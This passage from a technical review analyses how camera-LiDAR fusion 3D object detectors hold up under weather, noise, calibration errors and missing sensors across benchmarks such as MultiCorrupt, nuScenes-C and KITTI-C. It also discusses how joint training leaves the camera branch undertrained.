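| Spatial misalignment | 0.809 | 0.714 | 0.705 | 0.715 | 0.685 | 0.731 |
| Temporal misalignment | 0.788 | 0.777 | 0.742 | 0.771 | 0.777 | 0.768 |
| Mean | 0.865 | 0.834 | 0.830 | 0.826 | 0.824 | 0.795 |

The explanation for TransFusion fits the pattern well. TransFusion retains the most accuracy under all three camera corruptions and the least when the LiDAR loses beams or points, though it trails BEVFusion by only 0.04 for beams and 0.02 for points.

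The gap between TransFusion and BEVFusion widens when very few LiDAR points are left. In tests by Ding and colleagues, TransFusion retains 7% of its mAP with a single LiDAR beam, and BEVFusion retains 16%. BEVFusion has the same type of detection head but feeds it the fused map, so camera features can help raise a peak in the detection heatmap.

That help is limited. When Ding and colleagues reduce the LiDAR's field of view from 360 to 120 degrees, BEVFusion's mAP falls from 68.5 to 22.0, and TransFusion's from 67.3 to 21.2. Both detectors keep roughly a third of their accuracy with a third of the LiDAR coverage. BEVFusion apparently detects almost nothing in the other two thirds, even though it still has clean camera features there.

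DeepInteraction has the lowest mean, almost entirely because of fog and missing cameras. Averaged over the other eight corruptions, it retains 0.816, compared with 0.821 for BEVFusion and 0.813 for TransFusion. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute the low mean to early mixing. That may explain the two large losses, but the results in the table do not show that early mixing is a general weakness. If it made a detector vulnerable to noise from either sensor, DeepInteraction should also do badly when the LiDAR loses points, but it comes second there.

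The benefit of SparseFusion's separate branches is just as hard to see. SparseFusion's mean is only 0.004 above that of BEVFusion, which simply stacks its features, and it retains less than BEVFusion in darkness, snow, motion blur and with missing cameras. Beemelmanns and colleagues also report a relative score, which puts SparseFusion's NDS on corrupted data an average of 3.0% above BEVFusion's. SparseFusion already leads by 2.4% on clean data, so most of this advantage is unrelated to corruption.

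CMT's lead is larger and more consistent. It retains 0.11 more than BEVFusion with fewer beams, 0.10 more under spatial misalignment, and about 0.05 more in fog, in snow and with fewer points. Its separate tokens or its training with missing sensors could explain the lead. No model in the comparison has only one of these features, and Beemelmanns and colleagues say the effect of the training needs further analysis. CMT does not beat BEVFusion when cameras are missing, even though it was trained with missing sensors, because BEVFusion loses so little in this test that CMT had hardly any room to improve on it.

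The type of corruption affects accuracy more than the model's design does. BEVFusion retains between 0.68 and 0.97 of its clean-data accuracy depending on the corruption, while four of the six models have average retention within 0.01 of one another.

### Both sensors at once

Bad weather affects the camera and the LiDAR at the same time. How the detector uses its sensors determines whether the combined loss in accuracy is larger or smaller than the sum of the separate losses.

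Suppose a corruption hides a share a of all objects from the camera and a share b from the LiDAR, independently of each other. Two extreme designs then lose the following shares:

| Design | Camera corrupted | LiDAR corrupted | Both corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough to find an object | 0 | 0 | a · b |
| The detector needs both sensors | a | b | a + b − a · b |

If corruption hides 40% of objects from the camera and, independently, 40% from the LiDAR, a detector that needs only one sensor to find an object loses nothing in either single-sensor test but loses 16% of objects when both sensors are corrupted. A detector that needs both sensors loses 40% in each single-sensor test and 64% in the combined test. The combined loss is less than the 80% sum because some objects are hidden from both sensors. A combined loss above the sum therefore suggests that the detector was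 using each sensor to find objects the other missed.

Ding and colleagues (March 2026) applied snow, fog and motion blur at the heavy level to the LiDAR alone, the camera alone and both. BEVFusion scores 68.5 mAP on clean data. Snow in the images lowers this by 5.5 points and snow in the point cloud by 3.7, but snow in both lowers it by 12.1. For all seven detectors, the table compares the sum of the two single-sensor losses with the loss when both are corrupted, in mAP points.

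| Detector | Snow: sum / both | Fog: sum / both | Motion blur: sum / both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 9.2 / 12.1 | 7.8 / 9.6 | 15.2 / 17.7 |
| MetaBEV | 9.2 / 12.1 | 8.4 / 9.0 | 14.4 / 17.2 |
| Ding and colleagues' own | 8.4 / 11.1 | 5.0 / 5.6 | 12.2 / 16.7 |
| AD_BEVFusion | 10.4 / 11.2 | 10.5 / 9.8 | 17.0 / 17.3 |
| TransFusion | 10.1 / 11.4 | 10.7 / 9.3 | 18.3 / 16.4 |
| UVTR | 14.0 / 15.5 | 11.8 / 9.3 | 18.4 / 21.5 |
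| FUTR3D | 30.0 / 34.9 | 9.6 / 7.8 | 31.3 / 32.7 |

When snow corrupts both the images and the point cloud, all seven detectors lose more accuracy than the sum of their losses when each input is corrupted alone. The same is true under motion blur for every detector except TransFusion, but in fog for only three of the seven. Fog can differ because foggy images may add little loss when the point cloud is already foggy. UVTR, for example, scores 56.2 mAP with fog in the point cloud alone and 56.1 with fog in both inputs.

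The detectors in this table differ in many ways besides their fusion step. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model against Weather Corruption*, made a more controlled comparison on KITTI. They built four fusion designs on the same backbone:

- The virtual-point design converts image pixels into extra 3D points and adds them to the point cloud.
- The voxel design, Focals Conv, combines the image with LiDAR features in voxels.
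- The ray design combines the two along lines of sight.
- The BEV design merges two top-down maps, as BEVFusion does.

The table shows how many AP points each design loses on cars in heavy simulated snow.

| Design | Clean AP | Loss, LiDAR only | Loss, camera only | Sum | Loss, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual points | 85.78 | 8.96 | 5.07 | 14.03 | 39.09 |
| Voxels | 85.52 | 26.31 | 21.25 | 47.56 | 58.39 |
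| Rays | 85.10 | 34.35 | 1.88 | 36.23 | 40.03 |
| BEV | 82.45 | 27.68 | 0.21 | 27.89 | 28.97 |

The virtual-point design copes best with snow in the point cloud alone, because its image-based points fill in for the damaged ones. When snow also affects the images, this replacement fails, and the loss rises to nearly three times the sum of the two single-sensor losses. The BEV design relies so little on the camera that snow in the images barely matters, so its loss with snow in both sensors is close to its loss with snow in the LiDAR alone.

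Tests that corrupt only one sensor can give a misleading ranking of fusion designs for bad weather. The virtual-point design scores 22 points higher than the BEV design with snow in the point cloud alone (76.82 against 54.77), but almost 7 points lower with snow in both inputs (46.69 against 53.48).

The more recent *MambaFusion* (2026) detector has the same limitation. It weights each sensor based on its estimated uncertainty and is much more robust than older detectors on nuScenes-C, but its gains are only modest when the weather degrades both sensors.

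### When fusion does worse than LiDAR alone

Corrupting both sensors can lower accuracy by more than the sum of the losses from corrupting each one alone. This may happen because bad images spoil good LiDAR data, or only because each sensor can no longer back up the other. Comparing fusion models with LiDAR-only detectors is a better way to separate these explanations, because those detectors don't use images.

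On KITTI-C, Dong and colleagues found that two fusion detectors scored far below some LiDAR-only detectors in bad weather. The table shows AP for cars, averaged over five severity levels.

| Corruption | SECOND (LiDAR only) | PointRCNN (LiDAR only) | EPNet (fusion) | Focals Conv (fusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.59 | 80.57 | 82.72 | 85.88 |
| Fog | 74.10 | 72.14 | 44.35 | 44.55 |
| Snow | 52.34 | 50.36 | 34.58 | 34.77 |
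| Rain | 52.55 | 51.27 | 36.27 | 41.30 |
| Strong sunlight | 78.32 | 62.78 | 69.65 | 80.97 |

EPNet, a fusion detector, scores slightly higher than the LiDAR-only SECOND on clean data but 30 points lower in fog. Dong and colleagues explain the gap in fog by noting that corruption reaches a fusion detector through both inputs. When they added noise to both inputs of Focals Conv, another fusion detector, it also did worse than LiDAR-only detectors.

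Part of the gap could come from differences between these detectors' LiDAR branches, since the LiDAR-only detector 3DSSD also scores only 45.89 in fog. But the LiDAR branch cannot explain all of Focals Conv's loss. When Huang and colleagues gave Focals Conv clean point clouds and put heavy fog only in the images, its AP fell from 85.52 to 61.46. All six LiDAR-only detectors in Dong and colleagues' tests score at least 78 on clean point clouds, so the foggy images must have spoiled detections that the point cloud alone could support.

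Fusion does not always cause such interference. The BEV design with the same backbone scored 82.34 on the same foggy images, only slightly below its 82.45 on clean data.

Results on nuScenes are also mixed. In fog, all three fusion detectors Dong and colleagues tested score between 53 and 54 mAP, about 10 points more than the LiDAR-only CenterPoint. In snow, TransFusion and BEVFusion still beat CenterPoint's 55.90, but FUTR3D scores 52.73. Dong and colleagues suggest that nuScenes detectors tolerate weather better because their training data include real rain. The fusion designs also differ, since both fusion detectors on KITTI-C work at the level of individual points or voxels, whereas the three on nuScenes-C use object queries or a BEV map.

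Yu and colleagues provide evidence that fusion design also matters on nuScenes. When they removed the camera images and left the point cloud intact, MVX-Net, which attaches image features to LiDAR data early in the network, fell from 61.0 to 32.7 mAP. That is far below the 56.8 that CenterPoint reaches without any images. TransFusion and BEVFusion lost only 2.0 and 2.4 points.

### What a calibration error does to the match

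The camera's geometry determines how far a calibration error shifts LiDAR points from their matching pixels. A LiDAR point that lies X metres to the side and Z metres ahead of the camera appears in pixel column

u = f · X / Z + u₀

where f is the focal length in pixels and u₀ is the column at the image centre. If the calibration is wrong by a sideways angle θ, a point near the centre of the image moves by

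Δu ≈ f · tan θ

KITTI's focal length is about 720 pixels, so an error of 2 degrees shifts a projected LiDAR point by about 25 pixels at any distance. Distant objects look smaller, so the same shift affects more of them. The rear of a car 1.8 metres wide covers 130 pixels at 10 metres, 43 at 30 metres and 22 at 60 metres. The error therefore mismatches about a fifth of the car at 10 metres, more than half at 30 metres and all of it at 60 metres.

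The shift in the scene grows with distance and reaches about 1 metre at 30 metres. An error in the sensor's position matters much less. A sideways offset of 1 centimetre moves a point 30 metres away by only a quarter of a pixel.

The effect on the detector depends on the design:

- In point-level fusion, some of the car's points pick up image features from the road or from another vehicle.
- In a cascade, the wedge behind the 2D rectangle contains only some of the car's points, along with points from its surroundings.
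- In late fusion, the LiDAR box no longer lines up with its 2D box. For the car at 30 metres, a 2-degree error reduces their horizontal overlap to about a quarter.
- In BEV fusion, the camera features of that car land about 1 metre off, which is two or three squares on a 40-centimetre grid. Later filters can partly compensate.

A delay between the sensors causes a similar mismatch for moving objects.

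### Gao and colleagues' rotations

The table shows how much AP the same three detectors retain in the rotation tests by Gao and colleagues.

| Rotation | CLOCs | Frustum ConvNet | EPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| X axis, 0.5° / 1° / 2° | 0.96 / 0.83 / 0.57 | 0.92 / 0.79 / 0.48 | 0.93 / 0.80 / 0.46 |
| Y axis, 0.5° / 1° / 2° | 0.41 / 0.04 / 0.06 | 0.41 / 0.04 / 0 | 0.45 / 0.09 / 0 |
| Z axis, 0.5° / 1° / 2° | 0.96 / 0.83 / 0.56 | 0.92 / 0.79 / 0.48 | 0.93 / 0.80 / 0.44 |

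A rotation of 1 degree about the Y axis almost destroys the accuracy of all three detectors. The physical direction of this rotation is unclear because Gao and colleagues do not say which coordinate system they use. The rotation would turn the sensor left or right in KITTI's camera coordinates, where the Y axis is vertical, but tilt it up or down in KITTI's LiDAR coordinates, where the Y axis points sideways.

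Neither reading explains the whole table. A 2-degree turn or tilt moves every projected point by about 25 pixels, while a roll (rotation about the forward axis) leaves points near the image centre almost in place. Two axes should therefore be harmful and one fairly harmless, but Gao and colleagues report one harmful axis and two milder ones with nearly identical numbers. Their results show that a small rotation can ruin accuracy, but they do not establish which axis is the harmful one.

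The collapse may also have a cause outside the fusion step. Rotating the LiDAR moves the points themselves, and the detector's boxes move with them. KITTI requires an overlap of 0.7, and a box 1.6 metres wide fails this test once it is more than 28 centimetres too far to the side:

(1.6 − 0.28) / (1.6 + 0.28) ≈ 0.70

A car reaches this limit at 32 metres with a sideways rotation of 0.5 degrees, at 16 metres with 1 degree, and at 8 metres with 2 degrees. If the true boxes were not rotated as well, even a perfect LiDAR-only detector would fail on most cars.

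The results for CLOCs support this explanation. A 0.5-degree rotation moves a projected box by about 6 pixels, so a car at 30 metres keeps about three quarters of its horizontal overlap with the 2D box. CLOCs should still be able to match the two boxes, yet it loses 59% of its accuracy. The three fusion designs also lose almost the same amount as each other, which would be surprising if the loss arose mainly in their very different fusion steps.

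### Why nuScenes-C shows almost no loss

In Dong and colleagues' tests on nuScenes-C, spatial misalignment has hardly any effect. The table sets these results beside those of other benchmarks.

| Test | What the experimenters disturbed | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, nuScenes-C | Projection from points to pixels | FUTR3D 0.99, TransFusion 1.00, BEVFusion 1.00 |
| Yu and colleagues, nuScenes | Calibration of each camera, by 1 to 5 degrees | TransFusion 0.99, BEVFusion 0.99, PointAugmenting 0.93, MVX-Net 0.83 |
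| Dong and colleagues, KITTI-C | Calibration matrices | EPNet 0.42, Focals Conv 0.50 |
| Beemelmanns and colleagues, nuScenes | Apparently the points | 0.69 to 0.81 (NDS) |

Dong and colleagues' published code adds the noise to the matrix that projects LiDAR points onto the image. The points do not move, so the LiDAR branch still places each car correctly, and only the matching image features are wrong. Wrong image features reduce the accuracy of TransFusion and BEVFusion only slightly because, as Yu and colleagues showed, both models lose only about 2 mAP points even when cameras are missing. Yu and colleagues' own calibration test supports this.

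That test also shows that a wrong projection harms some designs. MVX-Net loses 17% of its mAP, and PointAugmenting, which also attaches image features to LiDAR points, loses 7%.

EPNet and Focals Conv combine the sensors at a similarly early stage, which may explain part of their much larger losses on KITTI-C. KITTI's strict overlap rule probably adds to these losses. KITTI also stores its true boxes in camera coordinates, so if the evaluation software uses the disturbed matrix to convert the predicted boxes, they end up in the wrong place. Dong and colleagues do not explain why their two datasets give such different results.

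MultiCorrupt also uses nuScenes, but its accuracy losses are much larger than those on nuScenes-C. In the code Beemelmanns and colleagues published for MultiCorrupt, spatial misalignment appears only in the program that alters point clouds, so the benchmark seems to move the points but not the images. The LiDAR branch then places objects incorrectly before fusion begins, as in Gao and colleagues' test.

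This casts doubt on Beemelmanns and colleagues' explanation that BEVFusion is sensitive because it uses projection matrices early. SparseFusion partly learns the alignment from data but scores only slightly higher than BEVFusion (0.714 against 0.705), and TransFusion scores lower (0.685). If the points move, all these detectors share an error that better matching alone cannot remove.

The two kinds of test correspond to different faults in a real car. If a camera turns on its mount, the LiDAR still measures positions correctly, so a detector that depends little on images loses almost no accuracy. A 2-degree turn of the LiDAR shifts every position it measures 30 metres away by about a metre, and even clean images help only if the network can use them to correct those positions.

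## Whether the camera branch is the more fragile one

Benchmark results differ on which sensor makes a fusion system more fragile. Gao and colleagues conclude from their KITTI tests that fused systems depend heavily on the camera and tolerate image noise less well than point-cloud noise. Yu and colleagues found the opposite on nuScenes and Waymo, where camera faults reduced the accuracy of fusion detectors only slightly, while LiDAR faults removed most of it. Both groups can be right about the systems they tested, because "fragile" can mean two different things.

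### Branch damage and reliance

A corruption damages a branch's own output, and a single-sensor detector gives an estimate of how badly. How much of that damage reaches the final boxes depends on reliance, the degree to which the fused output depends on the branch. As a rough guide,

fused loss ≈ branch loss × reliance

In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of camera and LiDAR occlusion in the same network. They took the outlines of real dirt patches from WoodScape, a dataset of soiled camera lenses, and blurred the matching parts of nuScenes images. For the LiDAR, they deleted points at random.

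| Input to BEVFusion | Clean mAP | Occluded mAP | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 35.6 | 20.9 | 41% |
| LiDAR only | 64.7 | 34.1 | 47% |
| Both, camera occluded | 68.5 | 65.7 | 4% |
| Both, LiDAR occluded | 68.5 | 50.1 | 27% |

On its own, the camera branch loses about the same share of its accuracy under moderate occlusion as the LiDAR branch does under heavy occlusion. Because the occlusion levels differ, this doesn't show that the branches are equally robust, but the similar losses make for a good test of how much the fused model relies on each sensor. About a tenth of the camera's loss reaches the fused output (4/41), compared with more than half of the LiDAR's (27/47).

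The relation helps interpret results but is not a law, because reliance on one sensor changes with the state of the other. In the same experiment, adding clean images raises accuracy by 3.8 mAP points when the point cloud is intact and by 16.0 points when it is heavily thinned. The relation also fails when bad data from one branch suppress good results from the other, as happens in CLOCs when the images are missing.

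### Noise and missing pixels on KITTI

The main evidence for a fragile camera branch comes from Gao and colleagues. The table gives retained accuracy for their seven systems, averaged over three severity levels except in the two columns for complete loss. The scores of the two depth-completion networks come from a rescaled distance error, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

| System | Gaussian noise: pixels / points | Impulse noise: pixels / points | No camera | No LiDAR |
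|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPNet (detection) | 0.98 / 0.71 | 0.98 / 0.79 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Frustum ConvNet (detection) | 0.66 / 0.92 | 0.66 / 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| CLOCs (detection) | 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.68 / 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| JMODT (tracking) | 0.86 / 0.81 | 0.86 / 0.94 | 0.13 | 0 |
| DFMOT (tracking) | 0.59 / 0.95 | 0.60 / 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| TWISE (depth completion) | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.98 | 0.50 | 0 |
| MDANet (depth completion) | 0.49 / 0.96 | 0.46 / 0.98 | 0.58 | 0 |
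| Average | 0.74 / 0.88 | 0.74 / 0.94 | | |

(The text of the paper gives 0.896 for impulse noise on points, but the seven rows average 0.94.)

The averages rest on fewer independent results than they appear to, because Frustum ConvNet, CLOCs and DFMOT all use the same image detector, Cascade R-CNN. Together these three retain only 0.64 under Gaussian pixel noise, while the other four systems retain 0.82, close to their 0.86 under Gaussian point noise. Under impulse noise the other four still show a gap, 0.81 against 0.92, but it comes entirely from MDANet. The result therefore reflects weaknesses in Cascade R-CNN and MDANet more than in camera branches generally.

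EPNet, by contrast, is more sensitive to point noise than to pixel noise, losing more than a quarter of its accuracy to Gaussian point noise and almost nothing to pixel noise. The same holds in the tests by Dong and colleagues, where it retains only 0.74 of its accuracy under Gaussian point noise. The LiDAR-only PointRCNN retains about as much (0.76), so clean images did not visibly protect EPNet.

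In Gao and colleagues' signal-loss tests, removing part of the image hurt six of the seven systems more than removing part of the point cloud did. EPNet was again the exception. With 75% of the pixels removed, four systems kept less than 20% of their accuracy.

Equal percentages look like equal severities here, but the two removals do different things. A thinned point cloud is still an ordinary point cloud, only sparser, and every training set contains sparse objects at long range. An image keeps its full grid, so each removed pixel has to take some value, presumably black. If a share p of the pixels turns black at random, the chance that exactly one of two neighbouring pixels is black is

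2p(1 − p)

When pixels are blacked out at random, each missing pixel next to an intact one creates a false edge. This affects 18% of neighbouring pairs when a tenth of the pixels are missing, 50% when half are missing, 38% when three quarters are missing, and none when the whole image is black. Partial removal therefore acts much like strong impulse noise.

This would explain an odd result for MDANet, which retains 0.58 with no image but fails when half or three quarters of the pixels are missing. Gao and colleagues likewise suspect that the remaining pixels interfere with the network. Yu and colleagues make a similar suggestion about dirty lenses, which reduced their detectors' accuracy more than a missing camera did. Their comparison does not establish this, because the dirt apparently covered every camera, while only one camera was removed at a time. When only the front camera was left,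 MVX-Net fell to 17.5 mAP, far below its 45.5 with dirty lenses.

Removing a sensor's input completely creates no false edges, and it reverses the ranking. All seven systems score zero without LiDAR, largely because of how they are designed, while four retain some accuracy without the camera. Frustum ConvNet and CLOCs also score zero without the camera, so Gao and colleagues' conclusion about dependence on the camera holds for them, but not for systems that use the image only to refine what the LiDAR branch has found.

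### Frozen frames and vanished objects on nuScenes

Yu and colleagues tested three such systems. The table compares their retained mAP on nuScenes with that of a single-sensor detector, CenterPoint for LiDAR faults and DETR3D for camera faults. The overall LiDAR score covers frozen frames, a narrower field of view and objects without points. The overall camera score covers frozen frames, missing images, dirty lenses and wrong calibration.

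| Fault | Single-sensor detector | PointAugmenting | MVX-Net | TransFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All LiDAR faults | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| All camera faults | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Half of LiDAR frames frozen | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Half of camera frames frozen | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Half of objects without LiDAR points | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The frozen frames are the most useful comparison because both sensors have the same fault, with half of the frames repeating old data, and it affects the two single-sensor detectors about equally. TransFusion nevertheless loses half of its accuracy when the LiDAR freezes and about 1% when the cameras do. The difference must come mostly from TransFusion's reliance on LiDAR, not from a more robust camera branch. The comparison is harder to interpret on Waymo, because DETR3D retains 0.80 of its accuracy with frozen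 images while CenterPoint retains 0.45 with frozen point clouds, and Yu and colleagues scored DETR3D there with a looser overlap threshold.

To test reliance on LiDAR object by object, Yu and colleagues deleted all the LiDAR points of each object with a probability of one half and left the images intact (last row of the table). A detector that could find cars from images alone would still have found many of the affected objects. TransFusion retains 0.52, practically the same as CenterPoint, which doesn't use images. With no LiDAR points at all, PointAugmenting, MVX-Net and TransFusion all score zero.

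Yu and colleagues attribute TransFusion's tolerance of camera faults to how little the images contribute. Adding the camera raises its clean NDS by only 1.5 points. A high score under image corruption can therefore mean either that a detector handles corrupted images well or that it makes little use of images.

### FUTR3D and TransFusion

Dong and colleagues' results for three fusion detectors on nuScenes-C show what happens when reliance differs between models. The values are retained mAP.

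| Corruption | FUTR3D | BEVFusion | TransFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise on pixels | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Gaussian noise on points | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Motion-compensation error (LiDAR) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.14 |

FUTR3D loses the most to pixel noise and the least to both LiDAR corruptions. TransFusion does the opposite, and BEVFusion is between them each time. Averaged over Gaussian, uniform and impulse noise in the images, FUTR3D loses 12.9%, BEVFusion 5.3% and TransFusion 2.5%. Dong and colleagues call this a trade-off and attribute it to how much each model relies on images and point clouds.

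FUTR3D loses more accuracy to noisy pixels, while TransFusion loses more to noisy points. This difference is stronger evidence than any single comparison of pixel noise with point noise, because all three detectors faced exactly the same corruptions. A badly chosen noise level would push all three in the same direction, so it could not explain the difference. The table covers only three models, though, which is too few to show that making a detector more robust to one sensor's faults always makes it less robust to the other's.

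FUTR3D also stands out in the tests by Ding and colleagues, who applied six LiDAR corruptions and six camera corruptions at the heavy level. It retains 90.0% of its mAP under LiDAR corruption but only 82.1% under camera corruption. TransFusion retains 88.9% under LiDAR corruption and 94.1% under camera corruption, BEVFusion 91.9% and 93.6%, and Ding and colleagues' own detector 94.3% and 94.5%. Ding and colleagues write that all models lose more to LiDAR corruption, which contradicts their figures for FUTR3D.

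Gaps of two to five percentage points depend heavily on which corruptions go into the average. BEVFusion's LiDAR average includes missing beams and incomplete echoes, each of which lowers its mAP by less than 2 points at the settings used. Most of FUTR3D's camera-side loss comes from snow and motion blur, while it retains about 96% of its accuracy under brightness and fog corruptions. Adding a few mild corruptions to one side of the benchmark could easily change which branch appears more fragile in BEVFusion, but would be unlikely to do so in FUTR3D.

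How robust the camera and LiDAR branches are relative to each other depends on the corruption, so testing only one corruption can be misleading. In fog on nuScenes-C, the two are about equally robust, with the camera-only BEVFormer retaining 0.79 of its mAP and the LiDAR-only CenterPoint retaining 0.74. Under Gaussian noise on their own inputs, the camera branch is far weaker, with BEVFormer retaining 0.36 and CenterPoint 0.77.

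### Why pixel noise and point noise have no common scale

Image noise changes brightness while point cloud noise changes position, so no formula converts a standard deviation of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 into one of 5 centimetres. Severity levels are not comparable across sensors either, because "level 3" only means that the corruption is stronger than level 2 for the same sensor.

The choice of severity level can decide which sensor looks more fragile. Gaussian noise on objects lowered the AP of Li and colleagues' LiDAR detectors by anywhere from 1.5 to 29.7 points, so comparing one extreme or the other with the same pixel noise could reverse the result. The result can also depend on whose version of a corruption is used, even when the versions share a name. Under impulse noise on points, EPNet retains 0.79 of its accuracy in Gao and colleagues' version and 0.99 in Dong and colleagues'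 version, slightly more than the 0.98 it retains under their impulse noise on pixels.

A fair comparison could start from a common cause, such as fog of a given visibility. Gao and colleagues match rain and fog across the sensors, but they corrupt both sensors at once, so their results do not show how much of the loss comes from each. Ding and colleagues corrupt the sensors separately, but they take their LiDAR fog from Robo3D and their camera fog from RoboBEV, which set their levels independently. No study in this group has applied matched fog to the images alone and then to the points alone.

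Noise has no such common cause, so its levels would have to be set by how often they occur on the road. One could record how much real sensors' pixel values and measured distances vary, then compare the noise level that each sensor exceeds in, say, 1% of driving time. The jitter that *Robo3D* applies to nuScenes is at least ten times the LiDAR's stated distance error, so it is an extreme case. Without a comparable figure for the cameras, nobody can tell whether a given level of pixel noise is equally extreme.

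To measure reliance alone, an experimenter can avoid physical units by raising each corruption until a camera-only and a LiDAR-only detector lose the same share of their accuracy, then applying those two settings to the fused detector. The single-sensor detectors should use the same branches as the fused one, as they do in Kumar and colleagues' work. Those detectors had nearly equal losses, 41% and 47%, although the researchers did not set out to match them.

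### How much reliance on LiDAR the data justify

Some reliance on LiDAR makes sense because it detects more objects than cameras do. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector (StreamPETR) and a LiDAR-only detector (TransFusion-L) on the same clean scenes and recorded which found each of 187,544 annotated nuScenes objects.

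| Objects | Both | Camera only | LiDAR only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.2% |
| Cars | 52.1% | 5.3% | 19.6% | 23.0% |
| Trucks | 46.5% | 2.9% | 24.2% | 26.4% |
| Pedestrians | 28.4% | 13.7% | 20.8% | 37.1% |
| Traffic cones | 30.2% | 16.8% | 14.3% | 38.7% |
| 0–10 metres away | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 metres away | 46.2% | 11.3% | 22.8% | 19.7% |
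| More than 50 metres away | 19.1% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 58.3% |

Together, the detectors found 68.8% of the objects. An ideal fusion system would find all of these and, when a sensor fails, lose only the objects that no other sensor can detect. It would lose about 13% of its detections without the camera (8.6 / 68.8) and about 33% without LiDAR (22.4 / 68.8).

The imbalance is far larger in real detectors. In Yu and colleagues' tests, TransFusion loses about 4% of its mAP when five of six cameras are missing, and all of it without LiDAR. The gap between a loss of a third and a total loss is too large to be explained by the difference between a share of objects and a share of mAP, or by the choice of detectors.

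The table also shows that neither sensor is better everywhere. Detections made only by the camera peak between 10 and 30 metres, where small objects return few laser points but still cover enough pixels. Cao and colleagues also report that LiDAR has a larger advantage behind the car than in front of it. The result for traffic cones needs some caution, because it is surprising that a camera-only detector could place nearly half of them accurately enough to count. The study counts an object as found if the predicted and true boxes overlap by more than 0.3 seen from above, which for a cone 40 centimetres wide allows an error of only about 20 centimetres along one side.

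### How training favours the LiDAR branch

If the data do not require such heavy reliance on LiDAR, the reliance probably arises during training. *Fusion4CA* (2026) describes excessive reliance on LiDAR as a problem in most BEV fusion methods, and researchers have recently run several experiments to find its cause.

The LiDAR branch learns quickly because distances make its task easier, and this could leave the camera branch undertrained. With the usual loss for yes-or-no decisions, the correction sent back to both branches is proportional to the difference between the predicted score and the right answer. Suppose a car is present, so the right answer is 1, and the camera features alone would give a score of 0.60. A camera-only network would learn from an error of 0.40. If the LiDAR features already raise the fused score to 0.95, the error is 0.05, and the camera branch receives a correction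 one eighth as large.

In *UBD-Bench*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured how fusion training affects what each branch learns. They trained a camera-only model and a fusion model, took the camera branch out of each and froze both branches. They then attached identical new output layers, trained only those layers, and compared the scores on clean data. Any difference in score comes from what the branches had learned before they were frozen. They repeated the test with the LiDAR branches.

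In every comparison that Liu and colleagues report, across ten models and four tasks, the camera branch scored lower after joint training than after training on its own. The size of the drop varied greatly. In the detector CMT, the camera branch fell from 36.43 to 10.50 mAP, and in BEVFusion it fell from 33.47 to 11.58, but in a network that predicts which cells of space are occupied, the drop was less than one point. The LiDAR branches showed no consistent pattern. CMT's scored 61.64 mAP alone and 61.88 after joint training, while one map-building model's gained 3.3 points and BEVFusion's lost 2.4 in map segmentation.

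The weakness extends through the whole camera branch. Liu and colleagues retrained BEVFusion's later camera layers from scratch and left only the backbone frozen. The detection gap shrank from 21.9 to 9.6 points but did not close, so the backbone had also learned less useful features.

These numbers may understate what the camera branch contributes. A camera branch that always works beside a LiDAR does not need to estimate distance well, and it may specialise in colour and texture instead. New output layers that receive only camera features would then give it a low score even though it is useful in the fused system. An experiment by the same group suggests that this is not the full explanation. When they trained the fusion model to keep its camera features close to those of a camera-only model, the branch recovered to 32.48 mAP and the complete fusion models also improved on all four tasks,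 so joint training had left useful image information unused.

These findings limit how far results from camera-only detectors apply to fusion. The camera branch inside a fused network differs from a camera-only detector and may be much weaker, even on clean images. Such weakness makes the fused output less sensitive to bad images, but it also leaves the network with a poor substitute when the LiDAR fails.

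Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CCF*, traced the imbalance to how training matches proposals to real objects in a detector whose branches propose objects separately. The detector assigns each real object to the one proposal that fits it best, and that proposal receives the main correction. On average, 9.375 objects per training sample were assigned to LiDAR proposals and 0.25 to camera proposals, a ratio of 37.5 to 1. Tested separately, the LiDAR proposals reached 67.75 mAP and the camera proposals 18.44.

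The camera proposals lost because of errors in estimating distance, not in recognising objects. Their distance estimates were off by an average of 1.78 metres in clear daytime scenes and 3.01 metres in rain. Within the image, their rectangles were more accurate than the projected LiDAR boxes in clear weather, in rain and at night. A badly placed proposal is rarely assigned to an object during training, so it gets little of the training that would improve its distance estimate.

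Two other studies fit this account. *Efficient Multimodal 3D Object Detector via Instance-Level Contrastive Distillation* (2025) reports that the two branches' features converge to different degrees in joint training, and that two-branch detectors sometimes do worse than LiDAR-only ones. *UniBEV* (2023) presents a detector designed to work with either sensor missing. Without LiDAR, it reaches only 3.0% mAP if it was never trained on camera-only samples. The LiDAR features are learned well from fused samples and need few LiDAR-only samples.

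Relying more on the camera improves accuracy only in some conditions. When Wu and colleagues gave the camera proposals separate training signals and changed nothing else, mAP rose from 41.9 to 42.8 in rain but fell from 42.9 to 42.1 at night, when images are less reliable than point clouds.

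## How tracking fails when detections degrade

A detector can find a car in one frame, miss it in the next and find it again in the one after. The tracker has to link the detector's boxes for the car across frames, because path-planning software uses the car's past positions to work out its speed and likely path. The detector's errors carry over into the tracks, and the tracker can add more by linking the wrong boxes.

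### Predict, match, start and end

JMODT, a tracker built on the deep-fusion detector EPNet, works in a typical way. Huang and Hao (2021), in *Joint Multi-Object Detection and Tracking with Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, describe steps that it repeats for every frame:

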